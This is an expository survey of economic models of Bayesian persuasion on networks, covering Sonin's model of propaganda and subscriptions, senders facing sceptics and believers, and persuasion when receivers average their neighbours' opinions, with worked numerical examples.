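Suppose the prior probability of the good state is 0.4. A citizen who supports the ruler gains 1/2 in the good state and loses 1/2 in the bad state, and she gets nothing if she stays out. She therefore supports the ruler if her posterior is at least 1/2, and without a report she stays out. If she follows a report with slant β, she gains 1/2 with probability 0.4 and loses 1/2 with probability 0.6β, so the report is worth 0.2 − 0.3β to her. She follows a free report as long as this value is not negative, so the largest slant she will accept is 2/3.

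Now let the report cost 0.05. A citizen who cannot hear it any other way subscribes only if 0.2 − 0.3β is at least 0.05, which limits the slant to 1/2. If she would hear it from others anyway with probability h, subscribing helps her only in the remaining cases, and the condition becomes

(1 − h) × (0.2 − 0.3β) ≥ 0.05.

For example, if her only neighbour also subscribes and passes the report on with probability 1/2, then h is 1/2. The report must be worth 0.10 to her, and the slant can be at most 1/3. With prior μ and cost c, the general formula is

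largest slant = (μ − 2c/(1 − h)) / (1 − μ).

(Sonin gives citizens 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. This doubles all the amounts, so the same cost is 0.10 in his units.)

The neighbour in this example knows only what the ruler told her, yet her presence forces the ruler to be more honest. The result would be the same if people passed on only reports that persuaded them, as in Zhang's model, because a citizen who hears nothing stays out, just as she would after a discouraging report.

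### Two citizens and one link

With two citizens, the ruler can aim for two subscribers or one. If both subscribe, both always get the report, but each could have heard it from the other with probability p, so the ruler has to reduce the slant as p rises. If only one subscribes, the slant can stay at 1/2, but the other citizen gets the report only with probability p. Sonin proves that the ruler prefers two subscribers up to some value of p and one subscriber above it. With the numbers used here, that value is about 0.59.

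| p | Subscribers | Slant | Average chance of getting the report | Support per citizen | Probability that a citizen is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | Both | 0.44 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | Both | 0.33 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | One | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 1 | One | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The last column follows from the model, although Sonin does not calculate it. A citizen without a report stays out and is right 60 percent of the time. A citizen with the report is always right in the good state, and is right in the bad state whenever the report is discouraging.

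A working link makes the report more honest, because the ruler has to offer more to keep both citizens paying. But it also lets one of them stop paying, and she then sometimes hears nothing. Just below the switch, only the first effect operates, and each citizen is right 84 percent of the time. Just above it, the slant jumps back to 1/2, one citizen may miss the report, and average accuracy falls to 68 percent. The ruler is indifferent between the two arrangements at the switch.

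Between the switch and p = 1, the two citizens are right less often than two isolated citizens would be, but they are not worse off. For an isolated citizen, the cost of getting the report equals its benefit, so she gains nothing overall. A citizen who sometimes hears it for free keeps the whole benefit when she does.

### Three people in a line

Now suppose Ann and Carla are each linked to Bob but not to each other. The best arrangement for the ruler again depends on p:

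- If p is below about 0.32, all three subscribe.
- Between about 0.32 and 0.73, Ann and Carla subscribe and Bob relies on them.
- Above about 0.73, only Bob subscribes.

When p = 1/2, Ann can hear Carla's copy only if both links work, which happens with probability 1/4. The ruler can therefore keep Ann and Carla subscribed with a slant of 4/9. Bob hears from at least one of them with probability 3/4. On average, 2.75 people get the report and 1.83 support the ruler.

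If the ruler wanted Bob to subscribe as well, the report would have to be completely honest, because Bob would hear it three times in four without subscribing. Expected support would then be only 1.2. If Bob alone subscribed, the slant could rise to 1/2, but Ann and Carla would each miss the report half the time, and expected support would be 1.4.

The ruler prefers subscribers at the edge because a subscriber in the middle does the most to discourage others from paying. Ann is one step from Bob's copy but two steps from Carla's. When p is high, however, Bob's reach matters more. At p = 0.9, no report is honest enough to keep both Ann and Carla paying, and the ruler can expect 1.96 supporters with Bob as the only subscriber.

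These figures assume that citizens settle on the arrangement the ruler likes best. At p = 1/2 and a slant of 4/9, Bob subscribing alone is also an equilibrium, since Ann and Carla then have no reason to pay. Expected support is then 1.33 instead of 1.83.

### Stars and well-connected people

The line of three is the smallest star. Sonin proves that in a star of any size, the number of subscribers in the ruler's best arrangement never rises as p rises. The person at the centre subscribes only when everybody does or when nobody else does. For numbers in between, all the subscribers are at the edge. While the number of subscribers stays the same, the slant falls as p rises, but it can jump up when the number drops.

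In the model of Kerman and colleagues, the sender also does best to ignore the hub of a star, because the hub sees every message. Here, the sender ignores the hub because other people won't pay for the report if she has it.

Sonin also considers the case where citizens' subscription costs are random and the ruler can give one citizen a free subscription. If p is high, the ruler should give it to the person at the centre. If p is relatively low, the ruler should give it to somebody at the edge, because more of the others will then still subscribe.

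The pattern holds even if citizens don't know the whole network. Sonin considers a very large network in which each person knows only how many links she has and how common each number of links is. People with few links subscribe, people with many links rely on them, and those exactly at the cut-off may do either. Well-connected people are therefore the least willing to buy the report, even when the ruler wants to reach them directly.

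### Adding links and people

A link between Ann and Carla closes the line into a triangle. Its effect on the ruler depends on p:

| p | Expected supporters, line | Expected supporters, triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 1.96 | 2.07 |

At p = 0.1 all three subscribe in both networks. Bob was the hardest to keep because he already had two subscribing neighbours, and the new link only gives Ann and Carla two as well. At p = 0.5 the link gives Ann and Carla a much better chance of hearing from each other. The ruler would have to cut the slant from 4/9 to 2/9 to keep both subscribed, and does better with a single subscriber. At p = 0.9 there is one subscriber even without the new link, and the link gives the report another route to the other two.

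Adding a person to a complete network can similarly lower or raise support per person. At p = 0.1, going from two people to three lowers it from 0.69 to 0.68, because each subscriber has more people to hear from. At p = 0.9, it rises from 0.67 to 0.69, because the report has more routes. Sonin writes that, at p = 0.9, adding the third person raises the slant and leaves citizens worse off, but his calculation gives the same slant in both networks. The people who do not subscribe are better off because they hear the report more often for free.

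In a large complete network, one subscriber can be enough for the signal to reach everyone, even if links rarely work. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that the working links almost certainly connect everybody once p, the probability that a link works, is well above ln(n)/n, where n is the number of people. For 1,000 people this threshold is about 0.007, or an average of seven working links per person. For this reason, Sonin prefers to think of a society as tightly knit groups with a few links between them rather than as one complete network, and he applies most of his results to a single group.

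### Percolation on a line and on a grid

To study larger societies, Sonin uses *percolation*, the mathematics of whether something can spread through a network whose links work at random. Simon Broadbent and John Hammersley introduced it in 1957. *What is Percolation?* illustrates it with a porous stone in a bucket of water. Each passage inside the stone is open with probability p, and the problem is whether water reaches the centre. The chapter also describes an orchard planted on a square grid, where blight passes between neighbouring trees with probability p. The farmer has to plant the trees far enough apart to keep p below a critical value, or one diseased tree could endanger much of the orchard.

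*Sixty years of percolation* (Duminil-Copin, 2017) reviews the results for an infinite square grid, in which everyone has four neighbours. Harry Kesten proved in 1980 that the critical value for the probability that a link works is 1/2. Below it, working links join people only into finite groups, and the chance that two people are connected falls exponentially with the distance between them. Above it, there is exactly one infinite group.

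On an infinite line, the critical value is 1 because the report cannot get around a broken link. Subscribers therefore have to be spread along the whole line. At a slant of 1/3, a subscriber keeps paying as long as she would hear the report for free at most half the time. The closest even spacing at which subscribers keep paying is every second person if p is 0.5, every twelfth if p is 0.9 and every 123rd if p is 0.99. The gaps grow without limit as p approaches 1, but for any p below 1, one subscriber reaches only a negligible share of the line.

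On the grid, the report can go around a broken link. If p is above 1/2, one subscriber can reach a fixed share of an infinite population. Let θ be the probability that a given person belongs to the infinite connected group. The report passes between two distant people only if both belong to this group, which has probability of about θ². Even a fully honest report is worth only 0.2, so nobody pays 0.05 for it if she would hear it for free more than three times in four. Once θ² exceeds 3/4, there can be only one subscriber, and the ruler chooses the largest slant, 1/2. Sonin also concludes that above some p below 1, a grid has a single subscriber and the largest slant.

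Sonin's formal condition uses θ where it should use θ². An argument by the mathematician Alexander Magazinov, in the same appendix, shows that a person far from any finite set of subscribers hears the report with probability below θ. The conclusion still holds, but it requires a higher p.

Magazinov's argument also shows that sometimes no stable set of subscribers exists. Suppose citizens stop subscribing exactly when their chance of hearing the signal from others reaches θ. If finitely many people subscribe, somebody far away has a chance below θ and wants to subscribe. If infinitely many subscribe, every subscriber has a chance above θ and wants to stop.

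When p is low, the additional routes on a grid hurt the ruler. Suppose half the people subscribe, alternating along the line and in a chessboard pattern on the grid. At p = 0.3, a subscriber on the line who cancelled would still hear the report 17 percent of the time, which allows a slant of 0.47. On the grid, the chance rises to 58 percent, which allows a slant of only 0.27. Sonin proves that when half the people subscribe, the slant keeps falling as the number of dimensions rises.

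### Why the ruler does best at the extremes

Somebody has to pay for the report, so its slant can never exceed 1/2, and support per citizen can never exceed 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.7. To reach 0.7, the ruler needs everybody to get the report at a slant of 1/2. This happens at p = 0, where everybody subscribes because nobody can hear it any other way, and at p = 1, where one person subscribes and everybody else hears it from her. At any p in between, either some people miss the report or the subscribers might hear it from each other, which lowers the slant.

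The ruler does equally well at p = 0 and p = 1 only if everybody has the same cost. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.10. At p = 0, the ruler's best slant is 1/3, which just persuades the people with the highest costs to subscribe, and support per citizen is 0.6. At p = 1, only the subscriber with the lowest cost matters. In a large population her cost is close to zero, so the slant can approach 2/3 and support 0.8. Sonin notes that the ruler gains more at p = 1 when costs differ.

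### The model as an account of propaganda

Sonin uses the model to explain why dictators isolate their citizens. He cites Hannah Arendt's remark that totalitarian leaders can expect complete loyalty only from people without social ties, and notes that the Soviet government discouraged even non-political activity outside official organisations. He concludes that the regime gets the most from propaganda when citizens are isolated from each other.

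The model supports this only in part. In it, isolation is as good for the ruler as perfect communication when everyone has the same cost, and worse when costs differ. Explaining why the Soviet government chose isolation requires another factor, such as the risk that people who talk to each other will organise or spread other news. A ruler worried about that would isolate people even if the report were free. The ruler can also lower the cost of access to propaganda, which Sonin says always increases its effect. If the cost falls to zero, the network no longer matters.

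Isolation also has drawbacks that the model leaves out. FREE Policy Briefs' *Censorship in Russia* cites an estimate that government internet shutdowns cost the world economy $19.7 billion in 2025. It also describes the argument that a regime that restricts communication too much loses information it needs to govern, such as how local officials perform. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, also stresses that autocrats need information from citizens about their grievances and support. In Sonin's model, information flows only from the ruler to the citizens.

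There is also little evidence for the account. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks*, the analysis is theoretical. Sonin mentions empirical studies of social ties and the rise of the Nazis, and of Chinese students who share dormitory rooms, but says neither examines how network structure matters. To test the model, researchers would need to observe who pays for the news, who hears it from friends, and how the slant changes when people talk more.

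Sonin's assumption that the ruler can commit to a slant matters less. He defends it by noting that dictators appoint biased editors instead of editing the news themselves. If the ruler can override the editors one time in five, the editors' own slant has to fall from 0.5 to 0.375 for a lone subscriber, which keeps the total chance of encouragement in the bad state at 1/2. Persuasion becomes impossible only if the ruler overrides them more than half the time.

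The second is that the ruler cannot tell citizens whether to subscribe. If the ruler could privately advise each citizen, the two-person example would change only near the switch. At p = 0.59, expected support would rise from 1.11 to 1.14, and at p = 0.75 it would not rise.

The model does not explain some propaganda. A report that citizens know to be false in every case has no value to them, so in the model nobody chooses to access it and it has no effect. But the Soviet Union held elections with one candidate and reported 99.9 percent support. Sonin (2025), in *The Reverse Cargo Cult*, explains such lies by arguing that when a politician tells an obvious lie, citizens think worse of politicians in general and become less willing to replace the ones they have. At a seminar in April 2026, summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Why Authoritarian Governments Tell Obvious Lies* (2026), he argued that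 Soviet propaganda shaped how people process information rather than whether they believed particular claims.

The citizens in the network model are also all alike. In a study of Turkey, Dræge, Lutscher and Knutsen (2026) start from the theory that propaganda that projects the government's power affects supporters and opponents differently.

Citizens in the model learn about the state only from the ruler's report. Suppose each citizen also has a private hint that is right seven times in ten. A citizen with a discouraging hint gives the good state a probability of 0.22. An encouraging report with a slant of 1/2 raises this only to 0.36, so she stays out and would not pay for the report. Neighbours could also share their hints, so links would carry information that the ruler does not control. Sonin says that the model extends easily to an opposition that sends its own reports, but does not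 work out that case.

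## Receivers who start from different beliefs

The citizens in Sonin's model all start from the same belief, as do the nine software customers. When beliefs differ, news that persuades one person can dissuade another. Suppose a company has six customers, each of whom buys if her posterior probability that the product is good is at least 1/2. Three are *believers*, whose prior is 0.6, so they would buy without further news. The other three are *sceptics*, whose prior is 0.3, so they would not. All six know that their priors differ, and none of them treats another's prior as evidence. The company earns a fixed sum per buyer and thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad.

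### Winning the sceptics without losing the believers

Suppose the company sends everybody the same message, and always an encouraging one if the product is good. The sceptics follow it only if 0.3 is at least 0.7 times the slant, so the slant can be at most 3/7. The company sends the discouraging message only if the product is bad, so the believers stop buying when they see it. Each customer buys with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/7 = 5/7, or about 0.71. If the company could send this message to the sceptics alone and tell the believers nothing, the believers would always buy and the average probability of buying would rise to 6/7, or about 0.86.

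A public message can also keep the believers buying. *Can Media Pluralism Be Harmful to News Quality?* (Innocenti 2021) calls the first kind of experiment hard news and contrasts it with soft news, in which neither message reveals the bad state. For these customers, soft news consists of a strong message, sent with probability 7/15 in the good state and 1/5 in the bad state, and a weak message sent otherwise. The strong message persuades everybody. The weak one lowers the believers' posterior to exactly 1/2, so they still buy, but the sceptics refuse. The believers therefore always buy and the sceptics buy one time in three, so the average probability of buying is 2/3.

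Innocenti proves that with two groups the best public policy is always either hard news or soft news. Hard news is better in this example, but soft news would be better if the company gave the good state a probability below 9/23 (about 0.39), because a company that expects bad news has more to lose by revealing it. Greater polarisation also favours soft news by raising this cut-off. In Innocenti's example of a vaccination campaign, with two equally large groups whose priors are 0.7 and 0.2, the cut-off is 11/17 (about 0.65).

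### Splitting the evidence among the sceptics

In Liporace's model, neighbours see each other's messages, and the sender knows only how many links people have within and between the two groups, believers and sceptics. The sender can therefore treat the groups differently but cannot single out anyone within a group. As in the model with a common prior, the sender's payoff lies between its payoffs from public and private persuasion.

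The sender gives believers uninformative messages, since believers need no persuading. Believers learn only from the sceptics they are linked to. If the three sceptics are all linked to each other and each believer is linked to one sceptic, sceptics each see three informative messages, including their own, and believers each see one.

The company can use this difference by making each message weak. In the good state, it sends every sceptic an encouraging message. In the bad state, it sends each sceptic an encouraging message independently with probability 0.754. All three messages are then encouraging with probability 0.754³ = 3/7, so a sceptic who sees three encouraging messages is just willing to buy. A believer sees only one message and refuses only if it is discouraging, so in the bad state she buys with probability 0.754, compared with 3/7 under the public message. Liporace gives the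 example of a drug company that runs many small, poorly controlled trials and advertises them to different people on social media. Sceptics are convinced only when they see several results that agree.

Her other strategy conveys the news only through whether messages match. The company gives each sceptic a red or a blue card. In the good state, it tosses one fair coin to choose a single colour for all the cards. In the bad state, it does the same with probability 5/21 and otherwise tosses a separate coin for each card. The three cards a sceptic sees therefore match with probability 5/21 + 16/21 × 1/4 = 3/7 in the bad state. Sceptics buy if all three match. A believer who sees one card learns nothing, because red and blue are equally likely in both states, so she always buys. The company gets the full private value of 6/7.

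The table gives the average probability that a customer buys when each believer is linked to one, two or all three of the sceptics.

| Sceptics linked to each believer | Public message | Weak messages | Matching colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Links between the groups therefore hurt the company, while links among the sceptics can help it. Suppose there are five believers and five sceptics, all the sceptics are linked to each other, and each believer is linked to two of them. A sceptic sees five messages, so each can be weaker, and weak messages yield 0.79 instead of 0.75. Liporace proves both effects for networks in which all members of a group see the same number of sceptics' messages, and expects them to hold on average in other networks.

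Liporace also proves that no third strategy of this kind exists if there are two types of message, the sender treats all sceptics alike, and the sceptics it targets always buy in the good state. Matching colours works only with enough links. With only two cards, separate coin tosses match half the time, which is more than 3/7, so a match could not persuade these sceptics.

The colours also have to be about equally common. Liporace's formulas allow unequal odds, and applying her theorem to the six customers gives unequal odds. One colour would then be rare, and rarer in the good state than in the bad. A believer who saw a single card of that colour would lower her probability of the good state to about 0.19 and refuse, which the formulas don't account for. With equal odds, as above, this does not happen.

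### Where splitting fails

When receivers share a common prior, the company has no reason to keep the news from anyone, and splitting the evidence into separate messages only makes it uneven. Suppose three people in a line all have a prior of 0.3. A public message persuades each of them with probability 3/7 in the bad state, the most any experiment can achieve. If the company instead calibrates weak messages for the two people at the ends, who see two messages each, the person in the middle sees three and buys with probability only 0.28 in that state. If it calibrates them for the person in the middle, the people at the ends never see enough evidence to buy, even when the product is good. Splitting matches the public message only if everybody sees the same number of messages.

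The same unevenness can hurt the company when priors differ. If the first network gains a fourth believer, linked to one sceptic, and a fourth sceptic with no links, the isolated sceptic sees one weak message and never buys. Weak messages then yield 0.706, slightly less than the public message's 0.714, although matching colours still yield 0.77. If every sceptic sees enough messages, splitting beats the hard-news public message whenever people on average see fewer of the sceptics' messages than the sceptics need. If some sceptics see too few, the company has to weigh the loss of those sceptics against the believers it keeps.

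Aiming at sceptics who see fewer messages does not solve this problem. Liporace shows that, in a network where all believers see the same number of the sceptics' messages, splitting does worse than a public message if the company aims at sceptics who see no more of these messages than the believers do.

She also argues that splitting is worth more when the sceptics are harder to persuade, because a public message would then have to reveal the bad state more often. For weak messages, this holds only until the sceptics become too hard to persuade. When sceptics see three messages and believers see one, weak messages raise a believer's probability of buying in the bad state by 0.33 if the sceptics' prior is 0.3, and by 0.38 if it is 0.2. At a prior of 0.01 the gain is only 0.21, because even a weak message has to be discouraging most of the time.

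Liporace's benchmark is a more serious limit, because she compares her strategies with hard news, while a sender that thinks the good state unlikely would do better with soft news. Suppose the company gives the good state a probability of 0.2 and each believer is linked to two sceptics. Hard news then yields 0.54, weak messages 0.60, matching colours 0.62 and public soft news 0.63. Liporace suggests combining soft news with her strategies but does not work out the results. The paper dates from September 2021, and Liporace still lists it as a working paper.

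### Messages that only the convinced pass on

Zhang (2024, last revised August 2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion about networks. In this model, the network is large and random, again with believers and sceptics, and only people persuaded by a message pass it on. The sender sends one message to a small number of people, whom it can choose using knowledge of the whole network.

How far the message gets depends on the *giant component*. In a large random network, at most one connected group contains a share of the population that does not shrink towards zero as the network grows. This group is the giant component, and it corresponds to the infinite connected group on Sonin's grid. A message that starts outside it reaches almost nobody.

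A message that persuades both types can travel through the whole giant component. A message that persuades only believers travels through the giant component that believers form among themselves. Sceptics with a neighbour in that component see the message but do not pass it on. A message that persuades nobody reaches only the people who got it from the sender.

Suppose half the population are believers, people have three links on average, and links form independently of beliefs. The giant component then contains about 94 percent of the population. Believers have an average of 1.5 links to other believers, and the giant component among believers contains about 58 percent of them. A message that persuades only believers therefore reaches about 58 percent of believers and, through them, about 58 percent of sceptics.

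Whether a message reaches a person depends on the network and not on the state, so anyone who sees it draws the same conclusion they would draw if it were public. Receiving no message is harder to interpret, because one may have been sent without reaching the person. This is less likely for someone with many links, so she learns more from receiving nothing.

### The sender's attitude to risk

Zhang's main result concerns a sender who is *risk-neutral*, valuing every adopter equally, or *risk-loving*, valuing each further adopter more than the last. In a large network where believers and sceptics have the same pattern of links, such a sender cannot do better than with the best public message.

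The proof uses public messages to reproduce what happens on the network. Among people with, say, four links, believers and sceptics are equally likely to see any message that spreads. The sender could issue each message publicly with the probability that these people see it on the network, and send nothing otherwise. Believers and sceptics with four links would then act as often as they do on the network. The same works for any other number of links. A risk-neutral sender's payoff on the network is an average of payoffs it could get from public messages, so it cannot exceed the best of them. A risk-loving sender has a further reason to prefer public messages, because they make people act together.

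A *risk-averse* sender values each further adopter less than the last, and so may prefer a message that spreads through a network to a public one. After a public message, either all sceptics act or none do. A message that spreads through a network misses some people, so the sender can be sure of some support from the sceptics.

The gain can be large in Zhang's case of a threshold payoff, where the sender succeeds if a certain share of people act. Suppose the company needs 51 percent to buy in the population with three links on average. The believers, who make up 50 percent, will already buy. A public message still has to persuade the sceptics, so it succeeds with probability 0.71.

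The company can use the network to spread mildly bad news. It sends a message with probability 1 in the bad state and 2/3 in the good state, starting in the believers' giant component. A believer who sees the message has a posterior of 1/2, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 × 1, so she buys and passes it on. A believer who does not see it is more optimistic and also buys. A sceptic who sees it does not buy.

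A sceptic who hears nothing takes the silence as good news. She buys if her probability of seeing the message, had it been sent, was at least 0.8, which in this network requires at least five links. When the company sends the message, about 2.7 percent of the sceptics have five or more links and still miss it, and their purchases bring the total share of buyers to about 51.3 percent. When the company sends nothing, all sceptics with at least five links buy, and the total is about 59 percent. The company therefore succeeds whether or not it sends the message.

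A risk-neutral company would prefer the public message to this experiment, because it wins 71 percent of the population on average with the public message and 53 percent with the experiment. The method also requires a target close to the number of believers. Sceptics with fewer than five links never buy after silence in this network, whatever message the company spreads. If the company needs more than about 59 percent of the population, Zhang's result implies that it cannot beat the public message.

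### Better-connected sceptics and homophily

The sender wants sceptics to see persuasive messages and believers to hear little. It can come close to this if believers have far fewer links than sceptics. Suppose 60 percent of the believers have no links at all, and everybody else belongs to the giant component. The company spreads the hard-news message there, with a slant of 3/7. The isolated believers always buy, since they know that no message could have reached them. Everybody else buys with probability 5/7, so the average probability of buying is 0.3 + 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.80, up from 0.71. Zhang proves that if sceptics have sufficiently many links and believers sufficiently few, the network beats public messages even for a risk-loving sender. The theorem does not include a bound on how large the difference has to be.

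*Homophily*, people's tendency to link with others like themselves, does not have this effect. A message that persuades both types crosses between the groups, so the believers still see it. A message that persuades only believers spreads more easily among them and reaches them more often than it reaches sceptics, the opposite of what the sender wants. Zhang proves that if the believers are at least as well connected as the sceptics, a risk-neutral or risk-loving sender still prefers public messages, however strong the homophily.

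Homophily can also change which group is better connected. If everybody is equally sociable but links form more easily within groups, members of the larger group end up with more links. The result in favour of public messages then applies when most people are believers but not when most are sceptics, although that alone does not show that the network is better in the second case.

Zhang shows that the result holds even if those who refuse pass on discouraging messages that agree with their decision. It depends, however, on the sender contacting few people directly. A sender who could reach every sceptic could send them bad news in some of the cases where the state is bad, and otherwise say nothing. The sceptics would take silence as encouragement, the believers would hear nothing, and the sender would get the private value.

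### Why the two verdicts differ

Liporace and Zhang both study a sender who wants to win sceptics and keep believers, but they give it different tools.

| | Liporace | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| What the sender sends | A separate message to each sceptic | One message, to a few people |
| Who shares | Everybody | Only people the message persuades |
| How far messages travel | One step | Along any chain of persuaded people |
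| What the sender knows | How many links people in each group have | The whole network |
| Public benchmark | Hard news | The best public message |

Liporace's sender can give believers weaker evidence than it gives sceptics, because people combine several messages and believers see fewer of them. Zhang's sender knows more about the network but can make less use of that knowledge, because each person sees the whole message or nothing, and the sender can affect only how often each group sees it. A message that spreads widely reaches both groups about equally often unless one group is better connected.

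The two models also differ in which links matter. In Liporace's model, believers can have any number of links as long as few lead to sceptics, so homophily helps the sender. In Zhang's model, a believer needs only one link into the giant component, whether to a believer or a sceptic, to see a message that persuades both types.

Combining the two approaches by letting several messages circulate in Zhang's model can make its sharing rule inconsistent. In his example, a sceptic and a believer are linked. The sceptic gets good news that would persuade either of them, and the believer gets bad news that would persuade neither. The two messages together would persuade only the believer. If the sceptic shares her good news, the believer is persuaded and passes on his bad news, so the sceptic is no longer persuaded and should not have shared. If she does not share, the believer is not persuaded and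 keeps his bad news to himself, so the sceptic stays persuaded and should share. Zhang concludes that a model with several messages would have to specify who hears what and when.

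## Receivers who average their friends' opinions

The contradiction in Zhang's sharing rule does not arise if people exchange opinions instead of messages and average what they hear. In *DeGroot averaging*, each person repeatedly replaces her opinion, here the probability she gives to the good state, with a weighted average of her neighbours' opinions and usually her own. Golub and Jackson's *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010) credits the rule largely to the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974, and traces its roots to sociologists' measures of prestige from the 1950s.

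### Consensus and influence

Suppose Ann and Carla are each linked to Bob but not to each other. Everybody gives equal weight to their own opinion and to each neighbour's. Ann's opinion starts at 0.7, and Bob's and Carla's start at 0.

| Round | Ann | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| In the long run | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

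The opinion they all end up with is the *consensus*. We can find it without going through the rounds, because twice Ann's opinion plus three times Bob's plus twice Carla's never changes. That sum starts at 1.4, and once all three agree it is seven times the consensus, so the consensus is 0.2. It is a weighted average of their first opinions, and the weights, 2/7 for Ann, 3/7 for Bob and 2/7 for Carla, are called their *influence weights*. If Bob had started at 0.7 and the other two at 0, the consensus would have been 0.3.

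When links run both ways and everyone gives equal weight to each opinion they hear, a person's influence is proportional to the number of opinions she averages. When trust is unequal or one-sided, her influence is the sum of the influences of everyone who listens to her, each multiplied by the share of attention that listener gives her.

Opinions are sure to reach a consensus if the network has a path from everyone to everyone else and the opinions do not cycle. If nobody in the line counted their own opinion, Ann and Carla would adopt Bob's opinion each round while he adopted the average of theirs, and they could keep swapping opinions forever.

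Bob has more influence than Ann although he knows no more than she does. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) attributes this kind of influence to people's failure to account for repetition in what they hear. As a result, a person's influence on the group depends on both how accurate and how well connected she is.

Averaging can still lead people to the truth. In Golub and Jackson's model, each person starts with the truth plus an independent error. They prove that everybody's opinion in a large society converges to the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks towards zero as the society grows. This happens on a circle, where everybody has the same weight, but not in a star. In a star of 1,000 people who also count their own opinions, the hub's weight is about 1/3, so its initial error never averages out.

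A sender who designs everyone's information can remove the independence this result depends on. If all receivers get the same message, they all start with the same opinion, so averaging cannot cancel their errors.

### Why the network drops out

Corrao (2021), in *Targeting in Networks and Markets*, adds averaging to a persuasion problem. The sender commits to an experiment, and each receiver updates on her own message by Bayes' rule. The receivers then average their opinions until they agree, and the sender's payoff depends only on the consensus. If the nine software customers did this before deciding, they would all adopt or all refuse. The company would succeed whenever the consensus was at least 1/2, whatever the critical mass.

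Corrao proves that if receivers share a prior and the sender can reach all of them, a public message does as well as any private design. The best public message is the same on every network. With a prior of 1/3, the company therefore succeeds with probability 2/3, the value from a public message, even on the circle. If customers on the circle saw their neighbours' messages and used Bayes' rule instead of averaging opinions, the company would succeed with probability 14/15.

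The private experiment that works best on isolated customers does badly when customers average their friends' opinions. In the good state, all nine customers start at 1/2, so the consensus is 1/2 and the company succeeds. In the bad state, at most five start at 1/2 and the rest start at 0. Each customer on the circle has a weight of 1/9, so the consensus is at most 5/18, or about 0.28. The company therefore succeeds only when the software is good, which is one time in three.

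The proof shows that a public message can reproduce whatever consensus a private design leads to:

1. Each receiver's posterior averages to the prior, because she uses Bayes' rule.
2. A weighted average of the posteriors therefore also averages to the prior, whatever the weights.
3. With two states, any distribution of probabilities that averages to the prior is Bayes plausible, so some public experiment gives everybody exactly those posteriors.
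4. Receivers who start with the same opinion keep it when they average, so the consensus has the same distribution as under the private design.

With more than two states, the third step needs more care, because a receiver's expectation of the state cannot vary more than the state itself. Averaging never violates this limit, because a weighted average of several opinions varies no more than a single opinion could.

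The public copy produces each consensus as often as the private experiment does, but not necessarily in the same state. In the example, the private experiment leads to a consensus of 1/2 only when the software is good. The public copy leads to that consensus equally often, but the software is bad in half of those cases. This makes no difference to a company that wants sales in either state. If the sender's payoff also depends on the state, Corrao shows only that the public value is a lower bound.

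The sender does not need to know the influence weights, because the best public message is the same for all of them. A public message is also best before opinions reach a consensus, if the sender collects a payoff in every round and that payoff is a weighted sum of the same function of each person's opinion. Corrao also considers a sender that cannot commit in advance to how it will report what it learns. Public messages are still enough, and the sender gets what it would get from cheap talk with a single receiver, which is nothing for the software company.

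Private messages can help the company again if the group does not use a weighted average. If two customers always end up with the higher of their two opinions, the company can succeed every time by encouraging exactly one of them, chosen at random, in the bad state. Three customers who settle on the median opinion behave like a committee that needs two votes, so private messages give the company a 5/6 chance of success. Corrao proves that a public message is again best if the group instead leans towards its lower opinions and the sender wants high ones.

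### A sender who cannot reach everybody

The network matters again when the sender can send informative messages to only some of the receivers. In Corrao's model, the others keep the prior as their opinion and take part in the averaging. If the receivers the sender reaches have a total weight s, then

consensus = (1 − s) × prior + s × posterior.

Suppose there are two receivers, Ann and Bob, whose opinions have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in the consensus. (These weights arise, for example, if Ann gives Bob's opinion a weight of 0.2 in each round and he gives hers 0.3.) The prior is 1/3 and the sender needs a consensus of at least 1/2. If the sender reaches only Ann, her posterior x must satisfy 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6x ≥ 1/2, which means x ≥ 11/18, or about 0.61. Since her posterior must average to the prior, it can be this high with probability at most (1/3)/(11/18) = 6/11. If the sender reaches only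 Bob, his posterior must be at least 3/4, which can happen with probability at most 4/9.

| Receivers reached | Posterior needed | Slant | Sender succeeds | Pair acts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ann only | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Bob only | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

The last column follows from the slant, since the pair always adopts in the good state. A sender with less influence has to be more honest, because it must persuade the receiver it reaches strongly enough that the other adopts too. Corrao proves a similar pattern for payoffs that rise smoothly up to a threshold. In this example, the sender gains nothing by persuading receivers with a total weight below 1/4, because the consensus would stay below 1/2 even if they were certain of the good state.

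Corrao shows that the sender should choose the receivers with the largest total weight and send them all the same message. In a star of nine customers who also count their own opinions, the hub has a weight of 0.36, and reaching it alone gives the company a success probability of about 0.42. Reaching four of the other customers gives only 0.39. On the circle, reaching one or two customers is not enough, and reaching three gives 0.40. A company that can reach only a few customers should therefore start with the hub if customers average opinions, whereas in the model of Kerman and colleagues it does best to ignore the hub.

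In a very large network where nobody has much influence, a fixed number of contacts can barely move the consensus, so a sender who needs a consensus clearly above the prior always fails. If the payoff varies smoothly with the consensus, Corrao finds that, once the network is large enough, the sender does best to tell its contacts everything if the payoff curves upwards near the prior and nothing if it curves downwards.

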